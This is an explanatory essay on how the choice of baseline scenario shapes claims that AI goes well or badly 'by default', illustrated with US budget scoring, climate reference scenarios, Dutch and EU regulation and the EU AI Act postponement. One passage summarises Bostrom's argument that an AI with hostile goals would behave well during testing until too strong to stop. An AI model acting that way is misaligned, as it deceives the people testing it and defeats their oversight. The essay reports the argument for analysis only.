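# Choosing the baseline scenario in arguments about where AI goes by default

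## What a baseline is and what "by default" means in arguments about AI

A baseline is the scenario against which people measure an outcome, a risk or the effect of an action. Government economists compare a proposed tax cut with a projection of the budget without it, and climate researchers compare emissions cuts with a future without them. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) also use a baseline, usually without naming it, when they claim that the technology will turn out well or badly "by default".

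Suppose two analysts, Ruth and Karl, agree on every fact about AI. They expect the same systems in the same years, and they give the same odds on which safety methods will work and which laws parliaments will pass. Yet Ruth says AI is dangerous by default, and Karl says that by default it will probably go tolerably well. Ruth means a world in which companies and governments do nothing about the danger, while Karl means the world they both expect, in which worried governments pass laws and companies repair some of what breaks. More evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement, but each would accept the other's claim on learning which world it described.

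### The effect of an action is a difference between two worlds

The US Environmental Protection Agency has to estimate what its rules will achieve, so its economists have had to write down what they compare them with. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the proposed regulation. The analyst describes that world, describes a second world with the regulation in force, and subtracts:

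**effect of an action = outcome with the action − outcome under the baseline**

The baseline in this formula is a projection. EPA's analysts start from present conditions and estimate how population, technology, prices and existing policies will change them. A before-and-after comparison omits that step and can get even the direction of an effect wrong. If fraud committed with AI doubles in the year after a law passes, the law may still have worked, because without it fraud might have tripled.

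Nobody can observe the baseline, even in hindsight, because only one of the two worlds happens. EPA's economists sometimes estimate it by comparing regulated factories with similar ones the rule doesn't cover, but they still find it hard to separate a rule's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. Even that kind of comparison is impossible for a worldwide AI disaster, because there is no second Earth to compare with ours.

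Suppose now, with invented numbers, that Ruth and Karl assess a proposed AI safety law and agree on this table:

| World | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 20% |
| Companies and governments respond as the analysts now expect | 12% |
| The same responses, plus the proposed law | 8% |

Ruth subtracts from 20 and finds that the law is worth 12 percentage points, while Karl subtracts from 12 and gets 4. Their arithmetic is correct, but 8 of Ruth's 12 points come from responses that will happen whether or not the law passes, so a campaigner who advertises a 12-point improvement credits the law with other people's work. A legislator deciding how to vote needs Karl's number. If that legislator would accept the law's drawbacks only for a gain of at least 5 points, Ruth's number would lead to a vote for the law and Karl's to a vote against it.

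Ruth's number is also useful because it measures what all the protective measures achieve together, which matters to anyone tempted to abandon them all. Karl has to make sure that the 12% excludes any chance of this particular law passing. Otherwise he would be comparing the law with a baseline that already includes some chance of it passing, and the law would look less effective than it is.

### The main kinds of baseline

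People arguing about AI commonly use three kinds of baseline, and they often use a fourth scenario, the all-things-considered forecast, for the same purpose.

| Kind | Definition | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo baseline | Present levels, laws or practices stay fixed | Companies go on testing new models exactly as they do today |
| Trend extrapolation | A measured series continues along a fitted curve | The length of task that AI systems can complete keeps doubling at its recent pace |
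| No-intervention counterfactual | A hypothetical world without a named set of protective actions | AI development goes on, but nobody checks new models for dangerous abilities |
| All-things-considered forecast | A best estimate of what will happen, including how people and governments are likely to respond | AI in 2030, after the accidents, laws and safety advances that the forecaster thinks likely |

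"The status quo" can mean different things because laws have start and expiry dates. A current-law baseline follows the law as written, including those dates. A current-policy baseline assumes that policies now in effect will continue, even if they are legally due to expire. If a parliament has passed an AI law that starts in two years, a current-law baseline includes it from its start date, but a baseline that holds today's practice fixed never does.

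A curve fitted to several years of AI progress reflects the investment, research and regulation of those years. Extrapolating it therefore assumes that those forces keep their combined strength, which is different from assuming that nobody acts. A no-intervention counterfactual is only as clear as its list of removed actions. The world would be fairly familiar without future laws, but very strange without the testing that companies already do for commercial reasons.

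Forecasters can also make conditional forecasts, which hold only if a stated condition is met. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, "even assuming no further progress" on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In *The Problem*, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive response from governments. Most of the gap between the two numbers is surely a real disagreement about how hard alignment is, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because they assume different conditions.

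Other fields offer little help with vocabulary because they use it loosely. In climate research, the main point of comparison is generally called the reference scenario. Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2020) observe in *The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis* that this has often been one particular kind, a no-policy baseline, which assumes no deliberate effort to cut emissions. The UN Environment Programme defines baseline scenarios as ones with no climate policies beyond those already in force or planned, but then treats "no policy scenario" as another name for the same thing, even though a scenario with no policies would exclude existing carbon taxes. The same mistake is easy to make with AI, where "no new policy" and "no policy" sound alike, but only the first includes the laws and safety teams that already exist.

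Even EPA's glossary is ambiguous, describing a baseline first as an "initial, status quo scenario" and, in the next sentence, as the world as it would evolve without the policy. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent for a slow-moving industry. But AI technology changes within months, so its projected future soon differs from its present state.

### Prediction, measuring stick or stress case

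People who choose the same kind of baseline can still misunderstand each other about its purpose. One may offer it as a prediction, another as a reference point for comparing proposals, and a third as a stress case, a deliberately severe scenario used to test whether a plan would survive it.

Budget experts have had to distinguish the first two for decades. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives the US Congress cost estimates for bills, describes its baseline as a benchmark for judging the effects of proposed legislation (CBO 2026). In *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, the agency stresses that its baseline projections "are not predictions of budgetary or economic outcomes". They show how the budget would evolve under existing laws, including laws that everyone expects Congress to change. A CBO baseline can therefore miss the actual deficit by a wide margin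 and still have been a sound benchmark. EPA instead tells its analysts that their baseline should describe likely outcomes and avoid outliers, so it has to serve as both a prediction and a benchmark.

Readers understandably confuse these roles. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget points out in *The Better Budget Process Initiative* that budget baselines are used both to project current fiscal policy and to measure changes to it, so anyone who wants a deficit forecast may be tempted to treat the baseline as one.

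Stress cases come from testing whether banks and other institutions could withstand a shock. The baseline in such a test, according to Open Risk Manual's *Baseline Scenario*, is the expected course of events, and analysts judge unexpected ones against it. They use the severe scenario alongside the baseline, not as a replacement. An emergency planner may likewise assume that every safeguard on an AI model fails on the same day, without thinking this likely. Quoting the planner's scenario as a forecast is a mistake, similar to the one many readers made when they took a high-end climate scenario for business as usual.

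A good baseline can look bad when people mistake it for a prediction. Suppose a researcher estimates the risk from AI if nobody does any more safety work. Other people then do a great deal of safety work, no disaster follows, and critics cite the estimate as a false alarm, even though it was meant only as a point of comparison. Conversely, a forecaster whose prediction has failed can claim afterwards that it was only ever a hypothetical. Stating at the outset whether a baseline is a prediction or a point of comparison prevents both problems.

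A baseline used only for comparison still has to be realistic about what it includes. In Carbon Brief's *Why estimates of the ‘cost’ of climate action are overly pessimistic* (2022), a group of climate researchers argue that most estimates of the cost of cutting emissions use a reference scenario in which climate change does no economic damage. Cutting emissions then looks like a pure expense, because the estimates leave out the damage it would prevent.

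### Which world "by default" refers to

Probably the best-known use of the phrase in this field is "Is the default outcome doom?", a chapter title in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human abilities in nearly every area. Bostrom argues that the first such system might gain a decisive lead over everyone else, that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that most goals give a system reason to acquire resources, including those people need to live. He concludes from these claims that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

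In that argument's default world, somebody builds superintelligence, and the builders are not especially careless. Bostrom considers the objection that developers would first test such a system in a confined setting. He replies that a system with hostile goals would have reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop. His default therefore already includes ordinary testing, which he thinks could fail. This is a much stronger claim than "doom if nobody bothers with safety," which is how a reader might take the title.

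Other writers use "by default" to describe different scenarios. In *Alignment By Default*, an online essay, the default is that AI continues on its current trajectory, with more data, more computing power and researchers who keep whatever works in practice. The author puts the chance of getting aligned AI that way at about 10%. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso is far more hopeful. His essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that AI systems are already, by and large, coming to do what their developers intend. Transformer reports that he thinks current strategies will be enough, so his default includes those strategies and the people who carry them out. His optimism would no longer apply if companies dissolved their safety teams.

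Bostrom has since changed the comparison. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the idea that people face a choice between a "risk-free baseline" and a risky venture. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, and he answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds it with "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He objects to comparisons with Russian roulette and prefers to compare the choice to that of a heart patient considering dangerous surgery. Both can carry the same risk of sudden death, but a person who declines to play roulette goes home healthy, while a patient who refuses the operation dies of heart disease.

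A short calculation in the paper turns this into a number. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it arrives safely and medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Let *x* be the chance that launching it now kills everybody. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Almost all of that startling tolerance comes from the contrast between 40 and 1,400. Had Bostrom assumed that ordinary medical progress would give people 700 years anyway, the limit would drop to 50%, with no change to any assumption about AI.

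The calculation also counts only people already alive. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cautions that judging the best timing overall would require weighing other important factors. Olle Häggström does not accept the comparison even for the living. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he weighs the race to superintelligence against his own chances of reaching 65.

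### Who has to make the case

Choosing the default also gives a debater an advantage, because the other side has to argue for a departure from it and loses whenever the argument is inconclusive, as arguments about future technology usually are. With the same evidence, optimists have to explain what will prevent doom if doom is the default, while pessimists have to explain why AI is different if the default is that people will learn to handle it like any other technology. Bostrom's title puts the burden of proof on optimists. Many people who write "by default" don't argue for their choice of default, but Bostrom does so at length.

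"By default" can also state a rule for acting under ignorance rather than a forecast. *Shifting the burden of proof* describes such a rule among people who test AI models for dangerous abilities: if the testers find nothing, they presume by default that the model is safe. It argues that developers should instead have to show that a model is safe. Environmental regulators have had the same dispute. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a regulator who wanted to restrict a factory beside a fragile habitat once had to prove that it posed a meaningful danger. Under the precautionary principle, which a group of its supporters set out in the Wingspread Declaration, the burden of proof falls on the factory's owner instead.

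Neither rule adds any information about the factory or the model. Suppose that one new AI model in ten is dangerous and that the tests catch half of the dangerous ones. A clean result then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 5%. Whether 5% is low enough for release depends on how bad the harm would be and what would be lost by delaying, and calling the model safe "by default" leaves that question unanswered.

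A default offered as a forecast needs a different defence. Karl should tell Ruth which responses he is counting on and why he expects them to arrive in time, whereas Ruth should tell Karl which protective actions she has left out of her scenario.

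## Matching the baseline to the question being asked

Ruth and Karl could have avoided most of their dispute by writing down their questions before choosing a baseline. Ruth was asking what all the protective measures achieve together, and Karl was asking what will happen.

Building a detailed scenario takes a lot of work, so analysts often borrow an existing one and apply it to whatever they are studying, instead of choosing a baseline that fits their question. Climate researchers did this for years with no-policy baselines.

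### Four reference scenarios from climate research

Grant and colleagues object to that habit because a world without climate policy no longer exists. They cite a survey that found more than 1,200 climate laws and policies. An analyst who measures the cost of a new target against a world without them will probably overstate that cost, because the total includes effort that governments have already made. Grant and colleagues recommend choosing among four reference scenarios according to the decision at hand.

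| Reference scenario | What it assumes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| No-policy baseline | Policies up to a base year have had their effect on technology, but no climate policy follows | Measuring what current policies achieve, or when those policies may not last |
| Current-policy | Policies in force or planned continue into the future | Showing how much extra effort a target needs, or setting a target where no long-term goal exists |
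| Current-ambition | Governments achieve what they have pledged | Deciding whether to strengthen a pledge |
| Central mitigation | The world or a country meets a given target, with middling assumptions about technology and behaviour | Comparing ways to meet the target, or measuring how far policies fall short of it |

Despite its name, the no-policy baseline in this scheme keeps the cheap solar panels that past subsidies helped to produce and removes only later policy. An AI equivalent would keep every safety technique researchers have already invented and exclude new protective efforts from a chosen date onward.

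Britain has a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, so its analysts mainly need to compare different ways of getting there. Grant and colleagues would have them use a central mitigation scenario as the baseline, with a current-policy scenario to show scale. For example, if two routes both need £200 billion more investment than current policies would bring, a £20 billion difference in cost between them is relatively small. A no-policy baseline would be inappropriate because nobody in government is considering a return to having no climate policy.

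A government that is still deciding how ambitious to be should use its existing pledge as the baseline. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, did this when it compared a 1.5°C limit on warming with the 2°C limit that governments had already accepted. A pledge can exceed what a government's policies will deliver, so current ambition and current policy need separate scenarios. An AI company's staff may likewise fall short of its published safety commitments, and a baseline built from those commitments would count the broken ones as kept.

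Some governments have defined their climate targets as a percentage below a no-policy baseline. Nobody can know that baseline, and some governments have indicated they might revise it, which could weaken the target without changing the percentage. An AI company that promised to halve the risk from its models, compared with having no safeguards, could similarly keep its promise by raising its estimate of the risk without safeguards.

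The no-policy baseline is still essential for finding out what policies have achieved. The UN Environment Programme used one in 2019 to show that existing policies would cut carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 by only about 4 billion tonnes. Even in such evaluations, Grant and colleagues would put more weight on the remaining gap to the target than on the progress already made. That seems right for a government deciding what to do next, but not for one deciding whether to abolish its existing policies.

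They would drop the label "business as usual", partly because modellers have used it interchangeably with "no-policy baseline", a confusion that also surrounds the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5. Their deeper objection is that no future will be undisturbed, because either climate policy or climate change will cause substantial disruption. The same largely applies to AI for anyone who expects it either to transform the economy or to lead governments to stop it. Someone who expects AI progress to stall could still use the label meaningfully, but would have to argue that a stall is likely.

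### What governments require of their own analysts

Officials drafting a regulation face the narrower question of what that rule would change. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal rule-making, tells agencies how to answer it in Circular A-4. OMB issued the original in 2003 and a revision in November 2023. President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the original in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and the 2003 version has applied since.

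In one example from its 2023 draft, quoted by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), OMB wrote that if a harm is likely to get worse over time, the baseline should include the worsening. Withdrawing the revision did not make it acceptable to use a baseline that assumes conditions stay the same. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, had already graded agencies using criteria based partly on the 2003 circular, including whether each analysis described the likely world without federal intervention "not just now but in the future". Agencies averaged 2.4 out of 5 on that question between 2008 and 2010. Of 72 rules, 4 had an unclear baseline or none, and another 15 had one that the agency asserted without analysis or evidence.

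The two versions differ more on laws that Congress has passed but agencies have not yet turned into detailed rules. A *pre-statute baseline* describes the world without the law, and a *post-statutory baseline* describes the world with the law but without the agency's rule. Suppose Congress required AI developers to test their models for hacking ability, and an agency then wrote a rule that repeated the requirement and added a monthly schedule. If testing prevents 50 attacks a year, and the monthly schedule accounts for 5 of them, the rule prevents 50 attacks a year compared with the pre-statute baseline and 5 compared with the post-statutory one. Members of Congress reviewing the whole policy need the first figure, while officials choosing between monthly and yearly tests need the second.

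In the 2003 circular, OMB recommends a pre-statute baseline for rules that largely restate a law that might take effect without them. Agencies may use a post-statute baseline for the parts they can decide themselves, if they can separate those from the rest. The 2023 draft was more favourable to post-statute baselines. An agency that reported a rule's value under only one baseline could make the same testing rule look ten times more or less valuable.

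The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) requires officials always to consider leaving policy unchanged and to compare their proposals with that option. This baseline holds policy fixed while other conditions change. The Commission gives the example of a rule that makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If people drive as far as before, emissions fall by about 10%. If they drive 20% further, emissions rise by 8% (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). The rule still helps, because emissions would have risen by 20% without it, but it misses its objective and the Commission may need further measures.

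The Commission's baseline includes every relevant policy that officials expect to be in effect when the new proposal starts. Officials can also include the Commission's own proposals before legislators have adopted them, and should adjust for any substantial changes that legislators are clearly going to make. This goes further than US budget scoring, which generally follows laws already passed. If the earlier proposal fails, though, the baseline contains a law that was never passed, and the new proposal may look less useful than it is. The Commission suggests that alternative baselines can show the impact of related proposals.

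Policies with an expiry date are harder. The Commission offers two options:

- If an evaluation has found the policy ineffective, officials can let it expire in the baseline, unless there is a clear political commitment to continue it.
- If an evaluation has found it effective, they can assume that it continues, but should usually also analyse what would happen if legislators repealed it.

This makes the baseline depend partly on a verdict about the policy, which is awkward because the baseline is supposed to inform that verdict. The repeal option is therefore important. If the baseline already assumed that a successful AI testing law would be renewed, renewing it would appear to achieve nothing, and only a comparison with repeal would show what the law was worth.

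These rules may change, because the European Commission announced in 2026 that it would gradually work a wider reform of law-making into its guidelines and toolbox. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholars, published criticism that the reform puts speed first and legitimises a growing practice of cutting impact assessments short, which matters here because rules about baselines are of little use when officials don't assess a law at all.

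A Dutch case shows how much can depend on policy changes that an analyst leaves out. In 2013 the Dutch competition authority examined an agreement between energy companies to close five old coal plants five years early. It valued the cleaner air at about €30 million a year, less than the €75 million that higher electricity prices would cost consumers, and concluded that the agreement broke competition law. The government had the plants closed anyway. In *Anticipating future public policy changes in environmental cost–benefit analysis*, Noviello and Tey repeat the calculation under the rules of 2018. They keep the amount of pollution and the cost the same, and get a benefit of about €375 million.

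Part of that increase came from the government's new method and higher prices for valuing air pollution, which turned an annual net cost of about €46 million into a net benefit of €31 million. The rest came from counting carbon dioxide, which the authority had given no value because the EU caps total emissions. Under the cap, other companies could buy the permits that the coal plants no longer needed and emit the same amount elsewhere. The Dutch government later changed its view of this effect, and EU reforms began removing surplus permits from the market, so closing a Dutch plant could reduce Europe's total.

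Noviello and Tey argue that an authority which forecasts emissions and electricity prices should forecast public policy too. Their argument is strongest for the permit reforms, which changed what closing the plants would physically achieve. It is weaker for the higher pollution prices, which changed how much the government valued the same clean air, because it is less obvious that an analyst should adopt a future government's values. They also don't know whether the authority could have foreseen the changes. They make the modest and sensible suggestion that analysts check which policies are under review and say where a change would alter the result.

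### Five questions about AI

The same matching works for AI once the climate scenarios have been translated.

| Question | Suitable baseline | Reason | Error from the wrong baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen? | An all-things-considered forecast | Companies and governments will respond to events, and their responses affect the outcome | A no-intervention counterfactual omits protective responses and makes the future look too dangerous |
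| What would a proposed law change? | A forecast of the world without that law, including other laws due to start | Subtracting this world leaves only what the law adds | A no-intervention counterfactual credits the law with the work of other safeguards |
| What have existing safeguards achieved? | A no-intervention counterfactual that removes exactly those safeguards | Their achievement is the difference they make | A status quo baseline already contains the safeguards, so they seem to achieve nothing |
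| How much is left to do to reach a goal? | A current-policy baseline, set beside a scenario that meets the goal | The remaining work starts from where present policies lead | A no-intervention counterfactual counts finished work as still to do |
| What should planners prepare for? | A forecast together with stress cases | A plan has to cope with unlikely events that would do great harm | A forecast alone leaves planners unprepared for those events |

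Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country would suffer 100 serious AI-assisted cyberattacks a year without any safeguards and will suffer 40 under present policies. The government wants no more than 10. Existing safeguards then prevent 60 attacks a year, and new ones have to prevent another 30. A minister who measures the remaining task against the world without safeguards will count 90 attacks still to prevent, and may conclude that the goal is hopeless. If the minister instead uses present policies as the baseline for judging those same policies, they will appear to prevent no attacks, and the minister may cut their funding.

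It is harder to ask how much work remains for AI than for climate change. Climate modellers can work out which emissions are compatible with a 1.5°C limit. AI policy has no agreed goal that is as easy to measure, so anyone who asks the question has to specify a measurable goal first.

Planners may also find that no central scenario deserves much confidence. Grant and colleagues describe an alternative, robust decision making, in which analysts test each policy against a wide range of futures and look for a policy that performs acceptably in most of them. An AI agency could test an emergency plan against a stolen model, a failed safety test and an unexpectedly capable competitor without first deciding which was most likely. Grant and colleagues think the method is promising but harder to carry out and explain than a clear central scenario. Analysts can also include a central scenario among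 the futures they test.

Many questions about AI don't fit any row of the table until they are split. "Is AI under control?" could be a request for a forecast or for a verdict on existing safeguards, and the two answers can be opposite, since safeguards may have prevented a great deal of harm and still be too weak for what is coming.

### When one baseline is not enough

Matching a baseline to a question in this way assumes that there is only one possible future without new policy. Hourcade and Robinson (1996) argue in *Mitigating Factors* that over long periods there are several. Economists at the time usually estimated the cost of cutting emissions by comparing a single no-policy baseline with several policy cases, which Hourcade and Robinson thought could be fundamentally misleading.

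Countries with similar incomes can use very different amounts of energy, partly because of how people build their towns, travel and consume. These patterns reinforce themselves. People in a city designed around the car need cars, and converting that city to railways and bicycles later is far harder than converting a dense, medium-sized town. The same is true of technologies. Once one type of engine has attracted most of the research money, promising rivals may never catch up. Early choices can therefore lead to quite different futures, each internally consistent, and averaging those futures may produce one that could never happen.

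Many of those choices have little to do with climate policy. Hourcade and Robinson imagine that the climate debate had begun in 1973, just before France decided to build its nuclear power stations. A baseline without the stations would have had higher emissions, and the cost of the nuclear programme could have counted as a cost of climate policy. A baseline with them would have had lower emissions, but cutting those by a further 20% would have cost far more, presumably because nuclear power would already have replaced much of the coal and oil that was easiest to replace. Neither baseline includes any climate policy, yet the estimated cost of climate policy depends on which one is used.

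The IPCC's *Cost Implications of Different Scenario Approaches* defines the cost of a climate policy as an addition to a given scenario. Hourcade and Robinson conclude that there are as many cost estimates as possible baselines, and that two baselines may differ in emissions by more than either differs from its own policy case.

Early choices are harder to reverse in some parts of AI than in others. Developers replace their models within months, so they can abandon a poor design much faster than a country can rebuild its cities. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, is much harder to undo because nobody can recall every copy. Developers may publish or withhold weights for commercial reasons unrelated to safety policy. Without any new AI policy, the strongest models could therefore end up with a few companies or on anybody's computer.

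Suppose a proposed law would make AI companies watch for dangerous uses of their models. With invented numbers, its effect might be:

| World | Chance of a disaster without the law | Chance with the law |
|---|---|---|
| A few companies hold the strongest models | 10% | 6% |
| Anybody can download the strongest models | 25% | 24% |

The law lowers the risk by 4 percentage points in one world and 1 in the other. Without the law, the risk differs by 15 points between the two worlds. Somebody who worries more about powerful companies than about dangerous users might reverse the order of the rows, but would face the same difficulty. An analyst who thinks the worlds are equally likely would average them and find that the law lowers the risk by 2.5 points, from 17.5% to 15%.

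Even that average could be badly wrong. The law might discourage companies from publishing weights, because they cannot easily watch what people do with downloaded copies. If the law raised the chance of the first world from 50% to 70%, the risk with the law would be 0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 24% = 11.4%, and the gain would be 6.1 points. More than half of that gain would come from making the first world more likely.

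Hourcade and Robinson call this *endogenous uncertainty*, meaning that the odds of each future depend on what people decide now. They warn that assigning probabilities to the futures could therefore mislead decision-makers. The example suggests a narrower conclusion, that fixed probabilities mislead but an analyst can still use probabilities that change with the decision, given some evidence about how they change. For AI that evidence is often thin, and reporting each world's results separately is then more honest than reporting an average.

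They recommend several baselines built on different patterns of development and innovation. This is more demanding than making high, medium and low versions of one forecast. One baseline is often enough for a law that would take effect next year, because developers have already made many of the choices that matter. For a claim about AI in twenty years, replacing a no-policy baseline with a current-policy one does not answer their objection, because worlds with identical laws can develop very differently.

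## Holding things as they are: status quo baselines

A status quo baseline assumes that nothing changes, but not everything about AI can stay the same at once. Two analysts can therefore both truthfully say that they assumed no change and still make different projections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people hold 100 million conversations a month with an AI system and that 1,000 of those conversations help somebody commit fraud, a rate of 10 per million. If the number of conversations doubles, an analyst who holds the rate fixed will project 2,000 frauds a month. An analyst who holds the number of frauds at 1,000 is assuming that the rate halves, and therefore that safeguards become twice as good.

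The phrase needs a list of what stays fixed. For AI, the list usually has to settle five things.

| What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|
| The capability of the best models | More people use them, and find new uses for them |
| The rate at which capability grows | Capability itself, possibly a great deal |
| How widely people use AI | The models improve, so the same users can do more |
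| The law as written | Legal duties start and expire on schedule, and companies adapt |
| What companies and officials actually do | The models and the law move on while practice stays where it was |

Assuming that practices stay fixed can be surprisingly pessimistic. If a company spends 200 hours testing every new model, and each model can do more than the last, the same 200 hours cover a shrinking share of what could go wrong.

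CBO's budget baseline is a good example of a written list of what a baseline holds fixed. In its January 2026 forecast, CBO (2026) says it aims for the middle of the range of likely economic outcomes "under current law". The baseline is therefore an economic forecast conditional on a fixed set of laws. In the February outlook from CBO (2026), the economic forecast reflects trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and other laws as of 3 December, while the budget projections include laws in place by 14 January 2026. Readers can check each of these items later, which most claims about AI's default trajectory don't allow.

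### One tax law, two scores

In July 2025 President Trump signed the 2025 reconciliation act, a tax and spending law that its supporters call the One Big Beautiful Bill. CBO estimated that it would add just under $3.4 trillion to deficits through 2034 relative to a current-law baseline, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025). CBO also estimated that it would reduce deficits by $366 billion relative to a current-policy baseline.

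The sign flips because of tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 and set to expire at the end of 2025:

1. Under the law as written, those cuts would end, most people's taxes would rise in 2026, and the government would collect more money.
2. The 2025 act made the cuts permanent, so the government will not collect that money. The gap between the two scores implies that this costs about $3.8 trillion.
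3. The rest of the act contains new tax breaks and more money for defence and the border, but also large cuts to Medicaid, student loans and clean-energy subsidies. Together these provisions save about $0.4 trillion.
4. Under a current-law baseline, both parts count. Under a current-policy baseline, the 2017 cuts were going to continue anyway, so only the rest of the act counts.

| Part of the act | Effect on deficits against current law | Effect on deficits against current policy |
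|---|---|---|
| Keeping the 2017 tax cuts | +$3.8 trillion | 0 |
| Everything else | −$0.4 trillion | −$0.4 trillion |
| Total | +$3.4 trillion | −$0.4 trillion |

The government borrows the same total amount in both columns, but the current-policy baseline already includes $3.8 trillion more in deficits. Readers can use either column to work out how much the United States will owe in 2034, provided they add the effect to the baseline it was measured against.

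Politicians chose the second baseline. According to the notes to CBO's (2025) estimate of an earlier Senate version of the bill, a budget resolution had let the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee adjust the baseline for "current tax policy". The adjusted baseline extended 26 provisions of the 2017 act. The chairman's party was promoting the bill, which is a reason for suspicion but doesn't show that the baseline was wrong.

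Its defenders have a reasonable case. A family that pays the same tax rate in 2026 as in 2025 doesn't notice a tax cut, and few people in Washington expected Congress to let every one of the 2017 cuts lapse. CBO's usual baseline isn't purely current law either. Under a 1985 budget law, the agency must assume that large benefit programmes such as food aid continue after their legal expiry dates, although it assumes that most temporary tax cuts end. Defenders of the tax cuts can fairly ask why those cuts aren't treated the same way as spending.

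The argument for a current-law baseline is that it counts costs the original estimate left out. Congress kept the official cost of the 2017 cuts down by having them expire after 2025, so the estimate didn't include later years. If extending them is then counted as free, no official score ever includes those years. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year, and Congress passes it for one year, then renews it nine times for a year at a time. Under a current-policy baseline, the first law is scored at $100 billion and each renewal at zero, so the scores add up to $100 billion for a policy that cost $1 trillion.

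The 2025 act could start the same process again. The American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO’s Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) lists new tax breaks for tips and overtime that last only until 2028, so the $3.4 trillion score covers just a few years of them. Interest on the extra debt brings the act's cost to $4.1 trillion. The think tank's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill* reports that making ten of the temporary provisions permanent would add $858 billion, for a total of about $5 trillion. A future Congress that used a current-policy baseline could record that extension as free.

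The current-law score is clearly better for a legislator asking what it costs to keep the tax cuts, because the cuts would have ended unless Congress passed something. The current-policy score only compares the act with a plain extension of the 2017 cuts, which is useful to anyone choosing between two ways of extending them. It is misleading when a politician uses it to argue that the extension itself costs nothing.

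### British fuel duty

A baseline that follows announced policy can also be wrong in the same way every year. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must base its official forecasts of the British government's finances on the government's own policies and may not examine alternatives. For many years the stated policy has been that fuel duty, a tax on each litre of petrol and diesel, rises with inflation. But successive chancellors cancelled the planned rises, so the duty stayed at 57.95 pence a litre from March 2011 until March 2022, when Rishi Sunak cut it by 5 pence, supposedly for a year.

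His successors kept extending the cut. In the November 2025 Budget, Rachel Reeves extended it again, to the end of August 2026. She also scheduled its removal in steps by March 2027, with inflation-linked rises to follow. At that point, no planned inflation-linked rise had taken effect since early 2011, but the OBR has to include such a schedule in its forecast.

A simplified example shows why the error never wears off. Let the duty be 50 pence and inflation 4% a year.

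| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made before year 1 | 52.0p | 54.1p | 56.2p |
| Forecast made after the government cancels the first rise | 50.0p | 52.0p | 54.1p |
| What happens if the government cancels every rise | 50.0p | 50.0p | 50.0p |

The second forecast corrects the first year and then climbs as steeply as the first forecast did. Repeating this every year produces a series of upward slopes that all start on a flat line. This also helps chancellors meet the limits they set themselves on future borrowing, because money from a tax rise planned for year 3 makes the limit easier to meet on paper, and the chancellor can still cancel the rise in year 2.

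The OBR has flagged the assumption as a risk to its forecasts, but Parliament has good reasons for the rule that produces it. An official forecaster who guessed which promises ministers would break would be drawn into a political fight over every guess. Independent analysts don't have that problem. Planned rises in the duty have been cancelled for more than a decade, so an analyst who wants to predict revenue should give most of the weight to the established practice of not raising it.

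Even a flat baseline depends on what is held fixed. With inflation at 3% a year, a fuel duty that stays at the same number of pence for 15 years loses about 36% of its real value. It would have to rise by about 56% to keep that value. Drivers and finance ministers disagree about whether the status quo is the same number of pence or the same real value.

### A postponement in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties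 would have applied.

Whether the postponement saved companies money depends on the baseline. It delayed the duties for the first group by 16 months. If complying costs companies €300 million a year (an invented figure), the amendment saves them €400 million compared with the Act as previously written. But the duties did not yet apply in July 2026, so an analyst who uses that month's practice as the baseline will find no saving.

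Neither baseline describes what would probably have happened in August 2026. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were running late, which was one of the European Commission's main arguments for delay. Some companies would have complied anyway, some would have complied badly and others would have waited for the first fine. If half of the spending had taken place, the saving would be €200 million.

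| Baseline | Compliance costs saved | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| The Act as previously written, with full compliance | €400 million | 16 months of full protection |
| Likely practice, with half the spending | €200 million | 16 months of partial protection |
| Practice in July 2026, held fixed | Nothing | Nothing |

The saving and the entry in the right-hand column have to come from the same row. If a supporter of the delay claims the €400 million saving but tells job applicants that they are losing no protection they currently have, the supporter has taken the costs from the first row and the benefits from the last. An opponent can make the opposite mistake by counting 16 months of full protection as lost while insisting that companies save nothing because they had not yet had to comply.

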